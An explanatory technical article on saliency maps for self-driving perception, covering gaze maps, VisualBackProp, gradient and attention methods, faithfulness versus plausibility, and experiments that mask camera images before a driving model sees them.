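# Saliency maps in self-driving perception: using them to filter the camera image, and the risks of trusting them

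## What saliency maps are and how a driving network produces them

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores. Each score estimates how much one part of the image matters to a neural network's output or to a human driver. Software usually displays the grid as a coloured overlay, bright where the scores are high.

A camera behind a car's windscreen might capture a road between two painted lines, with a van parked on the right and trees and sky in the upper half of the frame. A saliency map of this frame might give high scores to the lines and the base of the van, and scores near zero to the sky. An engineer can use the map as a filter, called a saliency mask, by multiplying the image by the map or removing everything below some score, so that later stages process little besides the lines and the van. The map can also serve as evidence of how the network drives. If it came from the network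 that steers the car, high scores on the lane lines suggest that the network steered by them and not by, say, the shadow of a tree. The car's driving will show whether the filter was a good choice, but the map can be wrong about what the network used even when the car drives well.

### Gaze maps, computed maps and attention weights

The word "saliency" covers three different things in the driving literature, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

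A gaze map shows where human drivers look, either as recorded or as predicted by a trained network. The dataset behind *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) holds 373,488 image pairs from 35 drivers on real roads. Each pair has one image of the driver's face and one of the scene, with the point in the scene where the driver was looking. Counting those points in squares of 5 by 5 pixels gives a density map, and most of the density lies straight ahead. Other gaze data come from laboratories, where a device tracks participants' eyes as they watch recorded driving. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, describes maps made this way from 45 people. It warns that such data show where drivers looked rather than where they should have looked. In one of its examples, the map gives no weight to an approaching vehicle that should have received attention, and in another,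 attention moves off a pedestrian who is still crossing. *SalM²* (2025), which presents a very small network for predicting driver gaze, criticizes the early DR(eye)VE dataset for its narrow range of scenes.

Engineers compute a driving network's saliency map from the trained network itself, whereas a gaze map contains no information about any driving network. They use a separate procedure that reads the network's internal values or its derivatives, and running it does not change how the network drives.

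Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute while processing a frame to set how much information they take from each part of the input. Displayed as a picture, they look much like the other maps, but they are part of the model's own computation. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) also lists saliency methods and attention visualisation separately in its review of attempts to interpret driving models.

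### PilotNet's layers

Interest in these maps grew with end-to-end driving. A conventional self-driving system uses separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control, so after a mistake an engineer can look for the module at fault. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) define an end-to-end system as one in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. They note that such a model has few intermediate outputs to inspect, so it can be difficult or impossible to work out why it misbehaves.

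PilotNet, which the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is the best documented early case. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues had collected about 72 hours of human driving to train it by March 2016 (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Each training example paired one frame with the driver's steering at that moment, without labels for lanes or road edges. Steering was written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because the inverse avoids an infinite value on straight roads and passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

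PilotNet has nine layers: one that normalises the pixel values, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, sums them and adds a constant called the bias. It then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The resulting grid is a feature map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. PilotNet's first three convolutional layers use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the height and width at each layer. The last two use 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Since a filter applies the same weights at every position, the network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000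 adjustable parameters.

The three fully connected layers form the steering head. They take the last feature maps as one long list of numbers and reduce it, through successive weighted sums, to the single value 1/r. The top left of a feature map corresponds to the top left of the image, but the head does not preserve this correspondence. The designers meant the head to act as a controller, though they note that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the layers that extract features and the layers that steer.

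The deepest feature maps are coarse. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the network that outputs a path for the car to follow instead of a steering angle. It uses a modified residual design (a convolutional layout with shortcut connections) and takes in a colour image of 113 by 209 pixels. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of only 4 by 10 cells each, so the head receives 10,240 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the image about 28 pixels high and 21 wide, but draws on a larger area because the filters overlap.

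The original team first looked at the network's feature maps. The maps from the first two layers traced the outline of an unpaved road but contained mostly noise when the image showed a forest with no road. This is a useful check, but each layer contains dozens of maps, and a strong response in an early layer may not reach the steering head.

### VisualBackProp, step by step

VisualBackProp (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) combines all the feature maps into one picture. It is based on the intuition that feature maps from deeper layers contain less irrelevant information but have lower resolution than those from shallow layers. Multiplying a deep map by a shallow one should therefore keep the sharp detail only where the deep map is also active.

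1. Process the frame as usual. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps cell by cell, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map in the layer before it. The enlargement is a deconvolution, which spreads each value over the patch that the layer's filter covered, with all weights set to 1 and all biases to 0.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, cell by cell, by the averaged map of that earlier layer.
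4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, one layer at a time, until the result has the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the scores to the range from 0 to 1.

A toy network with two convolutional layers makes the arithmetic visible. Let the deep layer have two feature maps, A and B, of 2×2 cells:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

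In this example, the deep layer used a 2×2 filter moving two cells at a time, so the deconvolution copies each value into a 2×2 block. The second grid below is the shallow layer's averaged map. Its strongest response, in the top left, comes from branches against the sky, and the diagonal in the bottom right is a piece of lane line.

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&4&4\\1&1&4&4\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}5&3&0&1\\4&2&1&0\\0&1&0&3\\2&0&4&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&12\\2&0&16&4\end{pmatrix}$$

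(The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell.) Dividing by the largest value, 16, gives the final map:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0.06\\0&0&0.06&0\\0&0.06&0&0.75\\0.13&0&1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The branches produced the largest number in the shallow map, but they have vanished here because the deep map is zero there. The lane line appears as a thin diagonal, which the 2×2 map was too coarse to show. PilotNet's filters overlap, so neighbouring blocks add together where they meet, and the enlarged map is blurrier than in this example.

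The maps look sensible on real frames. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) shows maps in which lane lines and the bases of cars are bright while a nearly horizontal crosswalk line stays dark. Other maps highlight parked cars on a street without lane paint and the grass at the edge of another road. A monitor in the team's test car displayed the map live. In one scene, the map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, though to the team's knowledge no vehicle of that kind had appeared in the training data. The team also tested the maps by shifting the highlighted pixels sideways and recording the change in steering.

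The method was useful for debugging. Bojarski and colleagues computed the map of one frame at intervals during training, from a tenth of an epoch to 32 epochs (an epoch is one full pass through the training data), and saw the lane markings gradually appear. In one sharp turn, where the network's steering was off by more than 20 degrees, the map highlighted a poor visual cue. The 2020 version of PilotNet still computes its saliency map by upscaling, averaging and multiplying.

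The procedure uses the values in the convolutional layers but not the steering head. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) gives this omission as a reason to doubt that the highlighted region is the one that led to the output.

### Maps that start from the output

Gradient methods begin at the other end, with the number the network puts out. Let S(x) be that number for the image x. The gradient map is the derivative of S with respect to every pixel:

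$$M(x)=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

A pixel's score is the rate at which the output, S, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a classifier, S is the score of one class. For PilotNet, it would be 1/r, where r is the turning radius. To compute the map, a forward pass first turns the image into an output. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. Training also uses a backward pass to adjust the network's weights.

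Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allow that the speckle may be a true description of the network, but they suspect that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate, they moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The classification stayed correct throughout, while the partial derivatives at a single pixel swung considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

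$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here each ε is a fresh grid of random noise with standard deviation σ. A σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's brightness range worked well in their tests, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody had a correct map to compare them with.

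The same paper describes how much the picture depends on display choices. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and unless the software caps them (capping at the 99th percentile sufficed), the whole map may come out almost black. The person making the map must also choose whether to show negative gradients as negative or take absolute values. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which sharpens the picture but means that a pixel with value zero is never highlighted. If black is zero, the map for a black ball on a white background will not show the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

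Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, combines gradients with feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A¹, A², and so on of the last convolutional layer and ask how strongly the output y responds to each. The weight of map k is its average gradient over all Z cells, and the saliency map is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

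$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The toy maps A and B show how Grad-CAM differs from VisualBackProp. Suppose the average gradients are 0.5 for A and −1 for B. The weighted sum is then 0 and −0.5 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, and the ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Grad-CAM scores the two lower cells equally, but the plain average scored the right one four times as high as the left one because it counted B's activity as importance even though B was pushing the output down.

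When Grad-CAM is applied to steering instead of image classes, its ReLU removes the regions that favor one direction of turn. PilotNet treats right turns as positive, so a map computed for 1/r keeps the regions that push the car right and drops those that push it left. Showing both requires a second run on −1/r. The map is also coarse, with 14×14 cells in the classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software stretches it to cover the image.

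### Attention weights and rollout

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built attention into a steering network of the PilotNet type. Five convolutional layers turn an 80×160 image into a grid of 10×20 cells, with a list of 64 numbers, x_i, for each cell i. A further layer f gives every cell a raw score, taking into account a memory h of the preceding frames. A softmax converts the 200 scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

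$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp f(x_i,h)}{\sum_{j=1}^{200}\exp f(x_j,h)}$$

The network then multiplies each cell's 64 numbers by the cell's weight before passing them on. If attention were spread evenly, every cell would have a weight of 0.005. A cell whose weight is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the steering, so a dark area in this map is stronger evidence that the area had little effect than a dark area in a computed map. Bright areas don't always affect the steering, because the attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore added a step that removes bright patches with no effect on the output.

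Most current end-to-end driving models use transformers, whose main operation, attention, is repeated in every layer. A transformer cuts the image into pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers, called a token. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) examines Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving model that has 180 tokens per camera image in a 36-layer language model. In each layer, an attention matrix W records how much every token takes from every other. After a few layers, a token has absorbed information from many others and no longer stands for its own piece of the image, so a high weight on a token in layer 30 does not identify a place on the road.

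Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, note that each layer adds what it gathers by attention to what the token already held. They represent this by averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix I, and then multiply the results through the layers:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_l=A_l\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_1=A_1$$

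Most transformers have several attention matrices per layer, and W is their average. With two tokens and two identical layers, the calculation fits on a line:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&0.52\\0.39&0.61\end{pmatrix}$$

The last layer's weights, read directly, suggest that the first token gets 80 per cent of its content from the second, whereas rollout gives 52 per cent.

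Abnar and Zuidema checked this on text. They blanked out the words of 2,000 sentences one at a time, measured the effect on a small six-layer model, and compared the resulting ranking with the attention scores. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13), so the improvement does not carry over to every model. Rollout also isn't specific to any one output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers, so in a car the same map would have to account for both steering and braking. It also follows only the attention part of each layer, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that its "information flow" is not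 the exact evolution of the network's internal state.

### What each map costs to compute

VisualBackProp, attention maps and rollout use only numbers the forward pass has already produced. Grad-CAM also needs a partial backward pass, from the output to the last convolutional layer. A gradient map needs a full backward pass, and SmoothGrad with 50 copies of a frame needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

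An engineer studying recordings can wait for any of these methods, but a moving car has little time. PilotNet ran at 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame for all processing. On a laptop graphics processor, Bojarski and colleagues measured 2.0 milliseconds for a VisualBackProp map, about 6 per cent of that time. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules of redistribution, took 24.6 milliseconds, or nearly three quarters. The test car used a different computer, so these shares are only a rough guide. Delay matters even more for a filter than for a display, because the later stages cannot start until the mask is ready.

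### Faithfulness and plausibility

All these methods produce a map for any frame and any network, even a badly trained one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) judges such explanations by two separate standards, faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper is about language software, but the terms also apply to driving networks. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that changing the bright regions would change the network's output and changing the dark ones would not. It is plausible to the extent that the bright regions are the ones a driver would expect.

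A network might steer by the rule s = 0.1ℓ + 0.9f, where ℓ is the position of the lane line and f is the position of a fence beside the road. On the training route the fence runs parallel to the lane, so the car drives well. A saliency map that gives the fence 0.9 and the line 0.1 is faithful to this rule, but most people would think the saliency method had failed. They would find a map with the scores reversed plausible, even though it is false. The driving record would not expose the error until someone moved the fence.

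Something similar seems to have happened to PilotNet. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team tuned the network on data from the closed demonstration course. Shortly before the opening, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes until the engineers retrained the network, as Bojarski and colleagues report (2020). A faithful map of the network before retraining would presumably have shown some brightness on the fences and banners. The report also describes a similar trap. To teach the network to recover from mistakes, the team warped images so that the car appeared to be off-centre, which bent upright objects such as utility poles. A network could learn to steer by the bent poles and neglect the road. A faithful map of that network would look absurd, which would help engineers notice the problem.

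It is easy to make a saliency map that looks plausible but isn't faithful to the network. One could run an ordinary lane detector beside the driving network and present its output as the explanation. The pictures would all look right even though they didn't depend on the driving network. Jacovi and Goldberg give a subtler example for text, in which an explainer highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility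 in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Driving papers still present the plausibility of their saliency maps as a merit. *Latent-WAM* (2026) shows attention maps that concentrate on lane markings and drivable areas, while the same model without one of its training steps spreads attention over the background. That step may well improve the model, but the maps alone show only that the bright regions match what a person would pick. Panda and colleagues make a similar point about models that explain their decisions in words, where the rationale can be convincing even though the correct visual evidence did not cause the decision.

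Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. The practical question is whether a map is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

A map used as a filter has to keep whatever the later stages need, and the way to find that out is to drive with the filter in place. The map does not have to be faithful to a network. A gaze map has no network to be faithful to, but it may still keep the right parts of the frame. A perfectly faithful map of the fence-following network would make a poor filter because it would keep the fence and dim the lane.

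## Experiments that filter the camera image before a driving model sees it

By the early 1990s neural networks could steer a robot vehicle along a road, but they failed in heavy traffic and on city streets, where guardrails, crosswalks and other vehicles clutter the view. *Using a Saliency Map for Active Spatial Selective Attention* (Baluja and Pomerleau, 1994) proposed dimming the clutter before the network processed the image. This was difficult because it is hard to learn which parts of an image matter without first learning to steer, and vice versa.

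### A filter made from expectations

Their network learns to do the task and to predict the next image at the same time. It computes a list of numbers from the image, called a hidden layer. One set of weights turns those numbers into the answer to the task, and another turns them into a prediction of the next image. Prediction errors adjust only the prediction weights, so the hidden layer learns to store what is useful for the task and isn't trained to store anything else.

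When the next image x arrives, the software compares it with the prediction x̂ and multiplies:

$$\tilde x=m\odot x,\qquad m=s\big(|x-\hat x|\big)$$

Here s is an S-shaped curve that falls from about 1 for a perfect match to about 0 for a large mismatch. The network then processes the filtered image x̃.

The hidden layer encodes little about a distracting line that the task doesn't need, so the line is missing from the prediction, and the filter dims it because the mismatch is large. The filter also dims anything new for the same reason. If a person in a pale coat has just stepped onto a patch of road that the prediction shows as dark, the mismatch is again large. The filter cannot distinguish an irrelevant object from an unexpected one. Baluja and Pomerleau count pedestrians among the distractions for road following, though they say in a footnote that such features are extremely important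 for driving in general.

They tested the idea on two artificial tasks. In one, the network had to locate a tilted line that drifted slightly from image to image, while identical-looking lines appeared at random. In the other, it had to track a small cross that jumped between 16 positions by fixed rules, while a duplicate cross sometimes appeared elsewhere. The network could tell the targets from the distractors only by using the preceding images. The table gives the summed error over 10,000 test images.

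| Distractors in training / testing | Line, with map | Line, no map | Cross, with map | Cross, no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 12,672 | 10,241 | 7,174 | 7,104 |
| 1 / 0 | 18,696 | 14,336 | 4,843 | 31,673 |
| 1 / 1 | 26,178 | 80,668 | 10,427 | 150,078 |
| 1 / 2 | 52,668 | 97,433 | 94,422 | 227,650 |

In the cross task, each distractor had a 50 per cent chance of appearing. With one distractor, the map cut the average error on the line from about 8 output positions to 2.6, and cut the error on the cross by a factor of 14. On clean images of the line, the map increased the error because wrong predictions distorted an input that needed no filtering. These results are strong, but both tasks followed learnable rules. Neither tested a target that broke those rules, which is the case that matters when someone may step off a kerb.

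### Multiplying frames by a gaze map

Pal, Mohandoss and Mitra (2018), in *Visual Attention for Behavioral Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, took the filter from human drivers instead. People drove in the Deepdrive simulator while an eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. For each frame the team took the current gaze point and the four before it, threw out earlier points more than 10 pixels away, and averaged the rest with most weight on the current one. Around the resulting point μ they drew a bell-shaped map:

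$$m(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=20\text{ pixels}$$

Multiplying a frame by such a map leaves a pixel 40 pixels from the gaze point with 14 per cent of its brightness, and one 60 pixels away with about 1 per cent. The frames were 227 pixels across, so only a small area around the gaze point stays bright.

The team then trained a small convolutional network, RoadSal, to predict the map from the frame alone, using 80 per cent of 28,000 examples. Drivers mostly look at the far end of the road, near the centre of the frame, so a network can score well by always predicting a central blob. To discourage this, the team added four crops of every frame whose gaze point lay within a central square 40 pixels wide. Each crop was taken from a different corner, which put the gaze point off-centre.

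Gaze data are expensive, so they also tried a version without any. They first trained a driving network on ordinary frames and froze it. A second network then learned to produce a map a, which multiplies the frame before the frozen driver receives it. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

$$L=\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(\hat u_k-u_k)^2$$

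H and W are the height and width of the map, k indexes steering, throttle and brake, û is the frozen driver's output, and u is the recorded action. The first part alone would turn the whole frame black. The second keeps whatever the frozen driver needs to reproduce the recorded actions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two parts.

Finally, they trained three new driving models with the same architecture and settings but different inputs, and measured the mean squared error of each model's steering, throttle and brake outputs.

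| Input to the driving model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Original frame | 0.01369 |
| Frame × predicted gaze map | 0.01145 |
| Frame × map learned without gaze | 0.034 |

The gaze map reduced the error by 16 per cent, while the map learned without gaze raised it to two and a half times the original. The second result is a little surprising, since that map was trained explicitly to preserve driving accuracy. Perhaps the training gave too much weight to blacking out the image, or the map suited the frozen driving model but not the new one.

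Multiplying a frame by RoadSal's saliency map adds no information to it, because RoadSal computes the map from the same pixels that the unfiltered model receives. Any benefit must therefore come from making the driving task easier to learn, with human gaze as a hint about where to start. This hint would probably matter less as the amount of training data grows.

The test was open-loop. Deepdrive's built-in path follower drove the car, and the team compared each of the three models' outputs with the follower's recorded actions. A model's steering errors therefore did not move the car or affect the next frame. The average also gives a second of emergency braking the same weight as any other second. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from 2026, concludes that open-loop measures of distance from a recorded path are, by themselves, limited evidence of safe driving, and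 the same caution applies here. A 16 per cent improvement on this measure could mean safer driving, but a model could also achieve it by following lanes more smoothly while failing to detect a cyclist.

### Five ways to apply a map

Multiplying the camera image by the saliency map pixel by pixel is only one way to filter it. In the table, x is the camera image, m is the saliency map, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

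| Design | What the driving network receives | Where the map is 0 | Map needed while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | x ⊙ m | Pixels turn black | Yes |
| Soft mask | λx + (1 − λ)(x ⊙ m) | Pixels keep a fraction λ of their brightness | Yes |
| Extra channel | x and m, stacked | Pixels stay as they were | Yes |
| Parallel path | x in one branch, x ⊙ m in another | Black in one branch, unchanged in the other | Yes |
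| Guidance during training | x | Pixels stay as they were | No |

Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019), in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, compared several of these under the same conditions. They recorded the gaze of people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained a network to predict it. They then trained driving models on differently masked images and tested them, again open-loop, on 150,000 recorded frames. The mean absolute error was 0.0153 for raw images, 0.0168 for the hard mask and 0.0162 for the soft mask. The parallel path had an error of 0.0114, about a quarter lower than for raw images.

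Another model received every image through the same mask, the average of all the gaze maps. Its error was 0.0385, far higher than with the hard mask, although both masks blacked out similar amounts of the image. So the predicted maps kept most of what the recorded actions depended on, and they did so by changing with the scene.

The soft mask preserves the whole image and marks the important regions, yet it did no better than raw images on this measure. The two-branch model had the same information and did much better. Extra capacity may account for part of that gain, because the model had a second set of convolutional layers and none of the five models had two branches that both received raw images.

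### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose one of these masks is tuned to lane edges, so that it is 1 on the car's lane and its painted borders and 0 everywhere else. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, separated from the lane by a cycle lane 2 metres wide. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it covers 2 metres during a processing delay of 0.2 seconds and another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres while braking to a stop.

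Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is 15 metres away and crosses at 2 metres per second. The pedestrian's contrast against the background is 0.6, and the car brakes for any contrast above 0.3.

Without a mask, the car responds at once. It uses 10.3 of its 15 metres and stops 4.7 metres short.

With the hard mask, the pedestrian's contrast is 0.6 × 0 = 0 all the way across the cycle lane. After one second the pedestrian reaches the lane edge and appears in the filtered image, but the car has covered 10 metres by then and covers 2 more before the brakes act. Three metres remain. The speed at impact is

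$$\sqrt{10^2-2\times6\times3}=8\text{ metres per second}$$

By that moment the pedestrian is about a metre inside the lane, in front of the car. Changing the later stages can't help, because the pedestrian doesn't appear in their input until it is too late.

A soft mask with λ = 0.3 leaves a contrast of 0.18. If the designer adds the mask to a finished system and keeps the threshold of 0.3, the outcome is the same collision. Retraining on masked images might lower the threshold to 0.15, and the car would then stop in time. But a patch of fresh tar in the lane, where the mask is 1, may also have a contrast of 0.18, and the car would brake for that too. The later stages receive only the product of contrast and mask, so a strong object in a dim region can have the same value as a weak object in a bright one. (A real network also uses shape and position, which would often resolve this.)

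With a parallel path, the unmasked branch still carries the full 0.6, so the threshold can stay at 0.3. The car stops 4.7 metres short, and the tar patch causes no trouble. An extra channel would also preserve the 0.6. Both designs keep the pedestrian in the network's input, but the network may still learn to rely on the masked branch, where the lane is easier to find, if the training data contain few people stepping off kerbs.

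### Guidance during training only

A mask used only in training cannot hide anything from the model while it is driving, and it saves the time needed to compute a map for each frame. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* with CIL++, a driving model that processes three camera images with a convolutional network and then a four-layer transformer. The CARLA simulator labels what every pixel shows, so the team could make exact masks of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres.

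During training they added a penalty for the difference between the mask M, scaled so that its cells sum to 1, and the average attention weights A of the last transformer layer. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_j M_j\log\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

For example, a mask might give 0.5 each to two cells, one with a pedestrian and one with a lane line. If the network puts 0.1 of its attention on the pedestrian and 0.9 on the line, the penalty is 0.51. With 0.4 and 0.6, it drops to 0.02. The penalty is therefore large when a marked region gets very little attention, but small when the imbalance is modest.

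These tests were closed-loop, meaning that the model drove and faced the consequences of its own actions. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed. The driving score multiplies the share of each route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. After training on 14 hours of driving in one simulated town, the models drove in another town under unfamiliar weather, three times each:

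| Method | Success rate (%) | Driving score | Success rate with noisy masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL++ without masks | 41 ± 8 | 60 ± 5 | – |
| Extra channel | 42 ± 7 | 59 ± 5 | 35 ± 7 |
| Hard mask | 66 ± 9 | 77 ± 7 | 66 ± 7 |
| Guidance during training | 79 ± 13 | 86 ± 8 | 71 ± 6 |

The hard mask did far better here than in the 2019 comparison, probably in large part because this mask marks every nearby pedestrian and vehicle by design, including the one at the kerb, whereas a gaze map marks where someone looked. Supplying the same masks as an extra channel did not help, which again suggests that a network does not automatically use a map it receives.

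Guidance during training performed best, but its spread overlaps the hard mask's, and three runs are too few to establish which is better. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the hard mask and the extra channel relied on a separate network to predict the masks while driving, whereas the guided model trained on the simulator's exact masks. This difference reflects a practical advantage of guidance, since the guided model needs no masks while driving and so errors in predicting them cannot affect it.

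Guidance helped most when training data were scarce. With four hours of driving data, it raised the success rate from 16 to 65 per cent. With 55 hours from six towns, the success rate rose only from 70 to 73 per cent, but the driving score improved from 36 to 58 because the guided model committed fewer infractions. The 55-hour test took place in a town that was also in the training data, so its results show little about how the model would drive in new places.

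Porres and colleagues also present the guided model's attention maps as easier to interpret. The maps do look better, but training pushed them towards that appearance. A transformer also mixes information between tokens, so a bright cell over a relevant object in the last layer is weaker evidence of what influenced the steering than it appears.

### Lane detection that learns from its own maps

A network can also learn from its own attention maps. Hou, Ma and colleagues applied this idea to lane detection in *Learning Lightweight Lane Detection CNNs by Self Attention Distillation* (2019). Painted lines cover so few pixels that the labels give the network little to learn from. They noticed that attention maps from the deeper layers of a half-trained lane detector already outline the road and give some indication of the lanes. Their method trains each block of layers to match the attention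 map of the next deeper block.

The maps resemble VisualBackProp's averages. To make each one, the software squares the feature maps, sums them at every position, enlarges the result if necessary and applies a softmax. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring blocks' maps. After training, the detector no longer computes the maps or the penalty, so it runs as fast as before.

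| Network and benchmark | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ENet, TuSimple (accuracy, %) | 93.02 | 96.64 |
| ResNet-18, TuSimple (accuracy, %) | 92.69 | 96.02 |
| ENet, CULane (F1 score) | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| ENet, BDD100K (accuracy, %) | 34.12 | 36.56 |

TuSimple contains highway scenes, while CULane and BDD100K include crowded and dark streets. The F1 score combines the share of detected lanes that are real with the share of real lanes detected. The small ENet with distillation roughly matched SCNN. SCNN has 20 times as many parameters and took ten times as long per image.

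The variants that failed help explain why the method works. When the first block imitated the second, ENet's accuracy on TuSimple fell to 91.22 per cent, because early layers have to capture fine local detail that deeper maps have lost. Making deep layers imitate shallow ones also hurt performance, and maps computed from gradients barely helped. Hou and colleagues tested detection on recorded frames, so their scores don't directly measure driving. Because the deep layers act as the teacher, the method also seems unlikely to help a network detect something those layers have missed.

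### Limits of gaze as a target

Drivers spend most of their time following a lane or another car. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* that in-car recordings therefore contain very few emergencies, and that models trained on them tend to simply detect the vanishing point, where the road's edges appear to meet. The output of such a model is close to the average-gaze mask that more than doubled the driving error in the 2019 comparison. An ordinary test of gaze prediction may not reveal the problem, because predicting that the driver is looking at the centre of the image is nearly right for most frames.

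An eye tracker also records only one point at a time. Drivers can follow a second object without looking at it, and they sometimes look at trees and buildings. Xia and colleagues tried to address both problems in the laboratory. They selected 1,232 clips around braking events and asked 45 people to watch as if they were driving instructors. They combined the gaze of at least four viewers per clip, so the maps could mark several hazards at once and stray glances largely averaged out. In 71 per cent of comparisons, people judged these maps closer to where a good driver would look than maps of gaze recorded inside a car.

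To stop routine frames from dominating training, they also measured how much each frame's gaze map differed from its clip's average, and trained more often on the unusual ones. This is a clever use of gaze, because drivers look away from the road ahead mostly when something is happening. But a hazard that nobody in the data looked at still gets no weight.

In *Looking at the right stuff* (2020), Pal, Mondal and Christensen describe how models trained only on drivers' gaze can miss hazards. Drivers tend to look away from an approaching car or pedestrian once they judge that it will not hit them, even though that judgement may be wrong. In one example, the gaze-only models highlighted part of the car ahead and missed a pedestrian crossing illegally. Pal, Mondal and Christensen therefore add the outlines of all detected vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs to the gaze map before training.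 They keep the gaze data because a map of objects would be blank on an empty country road, where drivers still look at the lane and its edges.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly stopped blacking out pixels. The main exception is token pruning, which discards pieces of the image inside language-model-based systems to save computation. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze in the training loss to reduce causal confusion, where a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. For example, a model might learn to brake when it sees its own brake light come on. The method does not address confusion over time, such as repeating the previous action because drivers usually do.

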